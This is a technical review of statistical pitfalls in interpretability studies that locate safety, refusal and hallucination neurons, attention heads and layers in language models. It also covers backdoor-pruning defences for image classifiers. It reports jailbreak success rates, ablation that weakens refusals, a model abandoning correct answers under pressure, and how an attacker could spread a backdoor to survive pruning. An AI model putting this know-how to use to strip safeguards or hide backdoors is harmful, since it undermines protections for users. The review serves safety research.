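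Running several tests requires more random draws than running one. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) ablated the neurons associated with each of 16 concepts and compared each ablation with 320 random sets of the same size, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/321. The Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, requires the smallest of 16 p-values to be no more than 0.05/16, or 1/320, so 320 draws were barely sufficient. At the end of the model's training, the ablations for 8 of the 16 concepts had a larger effect than any of their random sets. Testing 1,024 attention heads separately with a Bonferroni correction would need 20,479 draws, although recording only the largest result from each draw would avoid this.

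Calculating a z-score from a few draws is a valid way around the minimum only if the null results follow a normal distribution. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, they did not. A few random sets contained neurons on which the model depended heavily, so the standard deviation kept growing as the researchers added draws.

### When more data cannot decide

Testing new prompts and repeating analyses reduce estimation error, which is variation in a result due to the choice of data, random seed or settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. More data can make researchers more certain that each explanation fits, but they still can't determine which one is right.

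In the paper's minimal example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test whether A alone explains the output, researchers fix B at 0 and find that the output still equals X. The same test succeeds for B alone and for the two together. A and B are equally simple explanations, so preferring the simplest one can't decide between them, however many inputs the researchers try. Ablating one unit at a time would be even more misleading, because the output would never change and both units would seem irrelevant.

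A different intervention distinguishes these explanations. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation based only on B. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based only on A, so only the explanation with both units fits. In a large network, the alternative routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention will reveal them. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until researchers find such an intervention.

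Some researchers expect better interpretability methods, rather than statistics, to solve these problems. The paper argues that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. Others believe that a network implements one true algorithm. The paper argues that even if it does, they still need evidence to identify that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations does not always help, as the tie between A and B shows.

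Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. The paper accepts this for observations, but a statement such as "this head carries out this step" implies a prediction about what an intervention would do. Finally, engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model. The engineers' view is still reasonable for monitoring, which needs only a reliable prediction. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

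### Matching the null to the unit

Random neurons from the same layers are a common control for ablation, but they can be a weak one. Ablating a very active neuron removes a larger term from the MLP's output, so it usually disturbs the model more than ablating a typical one. Ablating neurons chosen for high activity may therefore change the behaviour more than ablating random neurons, even if the chosen neurons have no special connection to it.

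In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a case in which a random control was misleading. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons still reduced the preference by 24%, so selecting and testing the neurons on the same questions could not explain the result.

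Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed this almost constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital. The random control could only show that these neurons mattered more than others, so the replacement test was needed to show that they did not hold the answer.

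Yavuz drew only one random group per question, but the effects of random groups can vary widely. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) ablated 140 channels in an image model, which reduced the paper's measure of an illusion by about 40%. Ablating 500 random sets of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, but the middle 95% of results ranged from a 28% reduction to a 21% increase. The selected channels still had an unusually large effect (p = 0.008), but comparing them with a single random set could have made that effect look much more or much less specific than it was.

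Researchers can match the controls more closely to the units they selected. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) compared its selected neurons with an equal number that had unusually large weights. Ablating the large-weight neurons made the model worse, but ablating the selected ones made it collapse completely. For learned features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added random features to the control until ablating them removed about as much from the residual stream as ablating the selected features. This separates the effect of removing those particular features from the effect of removing that much of the residual stream.

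A random subgraph is an even weaker control for circuits, because the search has already chosen among an enormous number of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, so two random circuits of 200 connections would overlap by only 0.3%. The typical pair of discovered circuits overlapped by 4%, which is far more than chance but still very little. Mahale warns that beating chance at this scale is not strong evidence.

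Even this weak comparison has to match circuits for size. Across all sizes combined, summaries of random circuits differed less often (68%) than those of discovered circuits (73%), because every random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touched all parts of the model and received the same summary. Among circuits of equal size, summaries of random circuits differed more often (42%) than those of discovered ones (27%).

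A stronger null would be to run the same search on networks with random weights and record how well the best circuit reproduces each network's output. Exhaustive studies of small networks have found circuits that fit even when the weights are random, so a trained model's circuit should fit better than the best circuits found in random-weight networks.

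## Neurons and channels as the unit

Neurons are the smallest parts of a language model that researchers usually list in full. Since 2024, many studies have reported sets of "safety neurons" or "hallucination neurons". Whether such a set shows where a behaviour is located depends on what the score used to select the neurons measures, and on whether other prompts or another selection rule would have picked the same ones.

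### How researchers choose neurons

The simplest method is activation contrast. Researchers record each neuron's activation in two situations and rank the neurons by the difference. The situations can be two sets of prompts, or one model before and after safety training. Researchers have used this method to search for neurons that respond when a model writes that it is being tested.

A sparse probe considers all the neurons together. Researchers train a classifier to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from the activations a₁ to aₙ:

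P(harmful) = σ(w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. During training, an L1 penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and researchers select the neurons with nonzero weights.

The L1 penalty tends to make a probe keep one of two similar neurons and drop the other. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the best total weight for them is 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. In real data, one neuron will fit slightly better by chance, so the probe tends to put the weight on that one. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so it spreads the weight across both neurons.

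Researchers can also test each neuron separately for significance and correct for the number of tests. Like activation contrast, this gives similar neurons similar scores.

Some newer scores also account for the model's output. *NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the probability of a safe answer changes as a neuron's activation moves from its value on a plain harmful question to its value when an adversarial prompt accompanies the question. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) alters a prompt, measures how much each neuron's activation changes, and multiplies this change by how far the neuron's output vector pushes the model towards words that begin a refusal.

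### The first safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used activation contrast on three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it further to avoid harmful replies. For every MLP neuron, they calculated the root mean square difference between its activations before and after this further training, over all reply tokens.

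To test the top neurons, the researchers copied their activations from the safer version into the version without safety training at every token as it wrote replies. A separate model scored how harmful the replies were. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6% of the total, brought the score to more than 90% of the safer version's. Copying those of 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The later conference version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports that about 5% of neurons are safety neurons.

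The harm score has no natural zero, so it is clearer to measure the share of the improvement that the neurons recovered, as in the patching experiments on Gaperon. Calculated from the reported scores, this share is 102% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma on the main test set, and 71 to 82% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The effect therefore carries over to new prompts, though less completely.

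As with ablation, random neurons from the same layers are a weak control here. The method selects the neurons whose activations differ most between the two versions, so copying a typical random neuron's activations changes much less.

The neurons are also not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues looked for neurons important to helpfulness, they found many of the same ones. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern that helpfulness training produces made the models less safe. The top safety neurons also promoted words with no visible connection to safety. The name "safety neuron" therefore describes a neuron's effect in one experiment, and the same neuron may have other functions elsewhere.

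### MLP or attention layers

A year later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about where safety neurons are. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, they reported that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat were in attention layers and 23% were in MLPs. Disabling these neurons weakened the model's safeguards far more than disabling the same number of random ones.

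The two studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues considered only MLP neurons and adjusted only the MLP layers during safety training, so their method could not have found safety neurons anywhere else. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention.

The 77% figure also depends on how the method compares the two kinds of layer. For a neuron in an MLP, the score is how much removing the neuron changes the MLP's output. For attention, it is the change in how much weight each position gives to the others. These quantities have different scales, but the method applies one threshold to both, so a different scaling could change the split even if the model stayed the same.

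The researchers also used only harmful queries to select neurons, keeping those that mattered for every one, so a selected neuron might matter for every harmless query too. A later summary by Yu and colleagues describes these neurons as dormant on harmless queries, but the selection did not test this. The original researchers later found that disabling the neurons barely affected general knowledge and arithmetic, which is some evidence of selectivity.

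*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) mentions the disagreement but does not resolve it. Resolving it would require applying one causal measure to both kinds of layer in the same model, with interventions that disturb the model equally.

The studies disagree about depth as well:

| Study | Model | Candidates | Where the selected neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
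| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Llama2-7B-Chat | Rows and columns in attention and MLP | Mostly attention; the early layers matter most |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons | All 32 layers, with a peak near layer 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues (Tripwire) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gate and up values in the MLP | Mostly middle layers, with a peak at 12 to 16; almost none early |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | MLP neurons | Layers 29 to 35, the last fifth of the model |

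Some of this spread comes from how neurons are scored. Liu and colleagues count only a neuron's direct effect on which word the model outputs. Their score leaves out the effect a neuron in layer 10 has by influencing layer 20, so it favours late layers. Tripwire reads activations only at the last token of the prompt. In the first few layers, that position has received little information from the rest of the prompt, so few early neurons can stand out.

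Pan and colleagues also selected neurons important for giving useful answers to ordinary questions. These were most common in the late layers, with a peak at layer 31. Depending on how many neurons they selected, 64 to 104 were also on the list of safety neurons. Two random lists of 2,000 would share about nine. The overlap is well above chance but only about 5% of a 2,000-neuron list, so by this method safety and usefulness depend mostly on different neurons, though not mostly on different layers.

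The safety neurons identified also depend on the language of the prompts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the safety neurons of two languages usually overlapped by less than 30%, and concluded that each language has its own. Liang and colleagues found more overlap among languages with plenty of training data than among those with little. Amplifying the English safety neurons also reduced harmful replies in other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* also identifies a subset of safety neurons shared by several languages. A set found with English prompts is therefore a reasonable first guess for French, but a poor one for a language that is rare in the model's training data.

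### Tripwire's filters

Zhao and colleagues (the Tripwire team) use more explicit statistics than the other studies. Tripwire is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The team recorded activations on 200 harmful prompts, 200 everyday instructions and 200 exam questions, then selected neurons in five steps:

1. Keep neurons with a higher average activation on harmful prompts than on everyday ones.
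2. Keep those that pass Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows the two sets to have different variances. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5% across all layers.
3. Remove neurons that also respond to exam questions.
4. Rank the rest by AUROC.
5. Keep a fixed number from the top, either 1,000 or 2,500 (twice as many for the largest model).

The third step uses a ratio:

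ρ = (exam average − everyday average) / (harmful average − everyday average)

If a neuron averages 0.2 on everyday instructions, 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0.7 on exam questions, ρ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This is above the limit of 0.5, so Tripwire treats the neuron as generally important and discards it.

Tripwire then holds every selected neuron at its average activation on harmful prompts, which makes the model refuse. A detector that reads the same neurons turns on this intervention only when a prompt looks harmful. The table gives results for the larger number of neurons. The first two percentage columns are averages over four kinds of jailbreak, and the last two show how often the model refused harmless requests.

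| Model | Jailbreaks that succeed, no defence | With Tripwire | Harmless requests refused, with detector | Without detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Scores on a test of general conversation fell by at most about 5% with the detector. Tripwire works well as a defence against these attacks, but the evidence that it has located the neurons responsible for safety is weaker.

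The paper's false discovery guarantee is valid but rules out very little. The paper presents it as a limit on the share of "irrelevant neurons", but the test can only establish that a neuron's average activation differs between two sets of prompts, which the team reports is true of almost every neuron. If at least 95% of neurons really differ, a method could select all of them and still keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

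The fixed number excludes many more candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 2,500 contains about 0.3% of them. Neither 1,000 nor 2,500 comes from a statistical test. The team fixed the number because no AUROC threshold cleanly separated the top neurons from the rest.

A less obvious problem is that Tripwire's first step depends on the sign of the up value, which is arbitrary. Reversing the sign turns a value that is higher on harmful prompts into one that is lower, which Tripwire would discard. Two models that behave identically could therefore yield different safety neurons.

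A neuron can also pass every filter because it responds to a prompt's subject rather than its harmfulness. A neuron that responds to any mention of weapons would be more active on harmful prompts than on everyday instructions or most exam questions. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how a museum stores old explosives, would work better for excluding it.

Holding the selected neurons at their average activations on harmful requests makes the model refuse even harmless ones, which is causal evidence that these neurons can trigger refusal as a group. However, the paper reports no test with random neurons, or with the 2,500 that ranked just below the cut-off. *SafeNexus* (2026), a study of models that also process images and sound, found that adjusting random neurons improved safety much less than adjusting selected ones.

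Tripwire's own comparison suggests that other neurons can work too. The team also selected neurons by the weights of a probe and held those at their harmful averages. Without a detector, 10,811 probe-selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B cut successful jailbreaks to 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for Tripwire's 2,500. The probe's set was larger and did more damage to ordinary conversation, so Tripwire's selection is more efficient. But if a different set can also trigger refusal, a neuron's presence on Tripwire's list does not show that it is necessary.

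### Hallucination neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether other neurons could serve in place of a selected one. A 2025 paper had claimed that a very small set of "H-neurons" predicts when a language model will give a false answer and helps cause such answers. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma.

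The researchers used three sets of 2,000 questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and questions typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). Each model answered every question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They measured how much each of the 348,160 MLP neurons contributed to its layer's output and trained a probe with an L1 penalty to tell the two groups apart.

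The probes needed between two and nine neurons. In Gemma, they reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedicine and 0.63 on search questions, where 0.5 is chance. These results support the predictive part of the original claim, though only weakly for search questions.

The researchers then ran three checks on the ten neurons that a repeat of the trivia search had selected in Gemma. They looked for unselected neurons whose correlation with a selected neuron was stronger than 0.7, whether positive or negative. They repeated the search on five bootstrap samples, which draw questions at random from the original set with replacement, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the results. Finally, they trained a probe with an L2 penalty and counted how many of the selected neurons were among its top-ranked ones.

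| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close partner outside the set | Bootstrap overlap | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner that the probe did not select. We would expect this if the L1 penalty keeps one neuron from each group of similar ones and drops the others. The study does not report how many randomly chosen neurons have such partners. If most do, correlation is a general property of the model, but the selected neurons would be just as replaceable.

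Comparing results across the sets of questions also indicates that two sets of neurons can carry much of the same signal without sharing any neurons. The neurons selected on trivia questions and those selected on biomedical questions had four in common, far more than chance would produce. Those selected on biomedical questions and on search questions had none in common, yet the probe trained on search questions predicted errors on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.81.

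The causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers switched the selected neurons off or doubled their output, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
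| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effect exceeds the random baseline, but their significance test compares the selected neurons only with the unchanged model. In Gemma, the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the 2.4-point drop for the selected neurons. In MedGemma, the random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points in the other direction, twice the effect of the selected neurons. With only one random-baseline figure per model, an effect of one or two points could easily be ordinary variation between sets of neurons.

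The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons cause false answers, switching them off should improve accuracy, but both switching them off and doubling them reduced it. A general disturbance to the model would do the same. Alternatively, the model may have refused to answer more often, which the scoring counts as wrong. The researchers did not test whether the interventions harmed the model's other abilities.

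For example, the searches found neuron 4146 in layer 16 of both models. A team could claim that this neuron's activity helps to predict false answers, and that the neuron probably belongs to a larger correlated group that carries this information. To claim that it matters more than the other neurons in the group, the team would have to ablate it and the others separately. Cavus and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but have not run them.

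### Changing the seed and changing the data

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much more stable selections. The method improves a model's refusals by retraining only its safety neurons. It trains a probe on each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then selects neurons whose weights are unusually large and positive for that layer. Like Tripwire, it counts gate and up values separately.

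Across ten models, changing the random seed used to train the probe gave an average Jaccard overlap of 77% (range 63 to 91%). Changing the source of the harmful prompts while keeping the same harmless ones gave 90%. Both figures are above the 45 to 69% for hallucination neurons.

The seed test varies only random choices during training, such as the probe's starting weights, and uses the same prompts in every run. A selection could therefore be identical for every seed and still change completely with new prompts. A bootstrap tests how much the selection depends on which examples the researchers collected, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of them and repeats others.

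A logistic probe with an L2 penalty has only one best solution, so with enough training every seed should end at the same weights. An overlap of 77% suggests that training stopped before that point or that many solutions fit about equally well. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to neurons near the threshold and to redundant ones. Cavus and colleagues also found redundancy, so the two studies agree more than their overlap figures suggest.

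Oddly, replacing the harmful prompts changed the selection less than replacing the seed did. This may be because the runs on different prompts shared a seed. With thousands of neurons, the prompts may not fully determine every weight, and the undetermined part of each weight stays close to its random starting value. Two probes with the same starting values would then select some of the same neurons whatever the prompts. Shuffling the labels, keeping the seed and measuring the overlap again would test this.

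The overlap also depends on the size of the sets. If two searches each select ten neurons and share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%, which falls short of the 70% standard that Cavus and colleagues propose. In sets of hundreds, disagreement over a few borderline neurons has little effect on the figure.

Resampling the data can also give a high overlap. When Liu and colleagues split their prompts in half at random and searched each half for 50 refusal neurons, the two lists shared 47, a Jaccard overlap of 89%. This is partly because half of each neuron's score, its push towards refusal words, depends on the model's weights and not on the prompts.

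### Stable neurons with no effect

A stable selection can still consist of neurons that have no effect on the behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B and ablated the 50 top-ranked neurons for each. For refusal and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the model's preference for the relevant words fell sharply. For the other six, including arithmetic, recalling facts and choosing between English and Chinese, ablation had no effect, even though the neurons responded strongly to the change in the prompt.

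Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model learned each behaviour. In their account, refusal and sycophancy involve later training that works against a habit from the original training, and this opposition can be concentrated in a few MLP neurons. The other behaviours are spread over attention. Two positive cases out of eight are weak evidence for a rule, and the pattern varies between models. The method found refusal neurons with a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but none in Gemma-2-9B.

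Even where the neurons matter, their role may be narrower than their name suggests. Ablating the refusal neurons of Qwen3-4B changed the form of most replies to 520 harmful requests, typically from a stock refusal to a warning about the law, but only three replies complied. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. In a smaller test in the same paper, they counted most of the changed replies as compliance, so this conclusion depends on how researchers classify a reply.

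The sycophancy neurons in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, are similarly imprecise. The model originally abandoned correct answers under pressure on about 37% of 30 questions. Ablating 20 of the neurons stopped this, but also made the model less likely to correct a false statement. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the set as a circuit for second-guessing, which covers both effects better than "sycophancy" does.

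### Channels and backdoors

In convolutional networks, researchers have used channels as the unit mainly to remove backdoors. A backdoored image classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer when the picture contains a trigger, typically a small pattern in a corner. The defender usually has the network and a few clean images but does not know the trigger, so they cannot directly compare triggered and clean inputs and have to score channels by indirect signs of the backdoor.

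In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used inactivity on clean images to identify channels that may be reserved for a backdoor trigger. They ranked the channels of a late layer by average activation on clean images and removed the least active ones until accuracy began to fall. They then retrained the network briefly on clean images. In the best case, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

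They also described how an attacker could defeat the pruning step by training the network so that the backdoor uses the same channels as ordinary recognition. No channel then serves only the backdoor, so removing it depends on the retraining. A channel's inactivity on clean images is therefore evidence that the backdoor is located there only if the attacker has not planned for pruning.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead choose which units to prune by their sensitivity. They make small changes to the network's units, chosen to cause as many errors as possible, and prune the units where these changes do the most harm. In backdoored networks, such changes tend to make the network give the attacker's chosen answer even without the trigger. The method needs only about 1% of the clean training data.

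A third approach needs no images. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses the weights to calculate an upper limit on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in its input. A small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere, so the method prunes channels whose limit is far above the average for their layer. NeST's rule for choosing neurons has the same form, and both rules will flag outliers in any layer that has them, even if those outliers are unrelated to the behaviour being sought.

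When pruning a group of channels removes a backdoor, some of those channels may have played no part in it, as with any group ablation. This hardly matters to a defender as long as accuracy stays high, but locating the backdoor would require testing smaller groups.

A channel also differs from an MLP neuron. Both apply the same weights at every position, but a neuron takes input from one position at a time, while a 3 × 3 filter takes input from nine, and horizontally adjacent activations share six of those nine. The 1,024 activations in a 32 × 32 map are therefore far from independent, and a significance test should treat each image, not each position, as one observation.

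Using channels keeps the number of tests manageable. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 4,800 channels, which contain more than 600,000 activations in the version for 32 × 32 images. Bonferroni correction requires a t-statistic of about 4.4 for the channels and 5.4 for the activations. Pruning a channel removes its filter at every position, so the channel is also the unit the defender changes.

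To use a channel as the unit, researchers must reduce its map to one number, and how they do this can hide a trigger. A 3 × 3 trigger affects at most 25 positions in the first layer's map. If each of these has an expected z-score of 2 and the noise is independent, the average over all 1,024 positions has an expected z-score of 25 × 2/√1,024, or about 1.6, which is lower than at a single affected position. As with token positions, taking the maximum preserves a strong local response. If the trigger always appears in the same corner, a defender who suspects this can test that part of the map alone.

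## Attention heads and layers as the unit

A language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has only about a thousand attention heads and a few dozen layers. Researchers can therefore change each head or layer in turn and read the model's replies, which would take far too long with neurons.

### How researchers test heads and layers

If x is the residual stream that enters a layer, a the output of its attention heads and m the output of its MLP, the stream that leaves it is

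x′ = x + a + m

Ablating a head removes that head's share of the attention output a. Ablating a whole layer removes both a and the MLP output m, but the residual stream input x still passes through, so later layers still receive everything that earlier layers added to it.

In activation patching, the result depends on which of these quantities researchers copy from the other run. Copying m tests one MLP, while copying x′ tests everything the model has computed so far, so a strong effect at layer 12 may come from that layer or any earlier one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a test of individual heads. The researchers paired a prompt that the model refused with one that it answered, copied the output of one head from the second run into the first, and checked whether the refusal disappeared. It disappeared only occasionally, mostly in late layers, and they suspect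 that the decision to refuse is spread over several layers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the five top-ranked heads in each model with random heads, which is a useful control.

Weight transplantation needs two versions of a model with the same architecture, only one of which has had safety training. Researchers copy selected weights from the aligned version into the unaligned one and count how many refusals this restores. *SafeMERGE* applies this method to repair models that lost some of their safety training during later fine-tuning. It merges in layers from an aligned version wherever the model has drifted too far from safe behaviour.

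Ablation finds the parts of a model that refusal depends on, while transplantation finds the parts that safety training changed. For example, refusal could depend on a head that already recognised dangerous requests before safety training, in which case transplanting that head would not restore refusal.

### MLP weights against attention weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, transplanted weights between the models in each of two pairs. The Qwen pair consists of the 28-layer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with safety training on about 15,000 examples. The Llama pair consists of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and a related safety-tuned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

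The researchers took three collections of harmful prompts and kept 30 from each that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. The table shows how many of the 30 the unaligned model refused after each transplant. The two rows for halves include both attention and MLP weights.

| Weights moved | Qwen: TwinPrompt | Qwen: SGXSTest | Qwen: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
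|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. When the researchers repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 new prompts, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8, a difference far too large to be sampling error. The model with transplanted MLPs also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 after the attention transplant.

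The comparison favours the MLPs because they hold about four times as many weights as the attention layers in the Llama model and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. Per weight transplanted, attention restored more refusals than the MLPs in two of the six comparisons and about as many in another. Counting weights is a crude correction, since safety training may have changed some weights far more than others. A fairer test would match the two transplants by the total size of the change to the weights.

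In the Llama pair, the transplant may also carry over the effects of more than safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the aligned model as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruction-following variant, so its weights probably differ from those of plain Llama-3.1-8B partly because of general training in how to answer requests.

Two other studies support the main result. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) built nearly the same kind of hybrid from the opposite direction, by giving an aligned model the attention weights of its base model. The aligned model stayed about as safe as before.

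*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 18 pairs of models before and after post-training. Before post-training, probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and they did so better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs. Post-training did not systematically improve this, but in all 18 pairs it increased how much more strongly the MLPs pushed the model towards refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If attention's contribution to refusal is already in place before safety training, transplanting attention from the aligned model should add little.

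Refusal can depend on attention. When Weng and colleagues patched attention outputs, the model's leaning towards refusal shifted. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, so attention affects refusal partly through those MLPs.

### The case for layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and transplanted one block at a time. The last column repeats the result for all MLPs together.

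| Pair and prompts | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 19 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
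| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

They also ran a greedy search for each row, starting with the block that restored the most refusals and then repeatedly adding the remaining block that raised the count most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, and the researchers conclude that refusal is concentrated there.

However, layers 8 to 11 never beat the next-best block by more than one refusal in 30. In both SGXSTest rows they only tied for first, and the researchers broke the ties by counting safe answers other than outright refusals. With 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11.

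The study accidentally shows how much such counts vary. The three greedy searches on the Qwen pair all end with every block transplanted, so they produce the same model. On 30 harmless prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, that model refused 3, 3 and 6 times. This gap of three refusals, probably due to random sampling, is three times the largest lead in the table. Reliably distinguishing true refusal rates of 13% and 11% would require roughly 4,000 prompts per block if the answers were independent.

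One block ranked first six times, which is still more than we would expect if all blocks were equal. But the three searches within a pair use the same weights, so they are not independent. If we count each pair as a single observation, the two pairs would agree by chance one time in eight.

The results for halves of the network also fit poorly with a concentration in layers 8 to 11. In the Qwen pair, the first half, which contains these layers, restored 24 refusals out of 100, while the second half restored 44. The evidence for the earlier layers is stronger in the Llama pair, where the first half did much better on two of the three prompt sets.

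The choice of prompts limits the claim further. Zong and colleagues kept only prompts on which the two models disagreed, in the larger test as well. This gives a clear contrast but leaves out every request that both models refuse, so the results concern what safety training added, not refusal as a whole. The unaligned model might also refuse one or two of the chosen prompts on a second try, so a block credited with two refusals may have restored none.

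### Why one score per layer is not enough

In the transplants, a layer's contribution depended on which other layers were transplanted, which contradicts the assumption behind a map that gives each layer one score. In the Qwen pair, layers 0 to 3 alone restored two refusals on TwinPrompt, but adding them to the other six blocks lowered the count from 24 to 19. In the Llama pair, layers 20 to 23 alone restored no refusals. Adding them last raised the count from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt, while adding them seventh lowered it from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest.

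Refusals fell at some step in five of the six searches. Drops of one to three refusals, including a fall from 64 to 61 in the larger test, may be a selection effect. At each step the search keeps the highest count, which favours lucky results, but at the last step only one block is left, so selection can't favour a lucky result there.

The table above gives stronger evidence, because the single-block tests involve no search. In the Llama pair, moving the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, but moving them all at once restored 21. On AdvBench the figures were 1 and 17. Someone who tested this model only one block at a time would conclude that its MLPs hardly matter.

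One possible reason is that refusal is all or nothing. Suppose a model refuses once the total push towards refusal reaches 10, and two blocks contribute 6 each. Neither block produces a refusal alone, so both score zero, but together they do. If each contributed 12, either would restore the refusal alone, and removing only one from the complete set would change nothing.

A threshold can't explain a real drop in refusals if every block pushes towards refusal. A transplanted layer also receives input from unaligned layers it wasn't trained with, so it may behave differently than in the aligned model. Measuring the model's relative preference for refusal words, instead of counting refusals, would help separate the two explanations.

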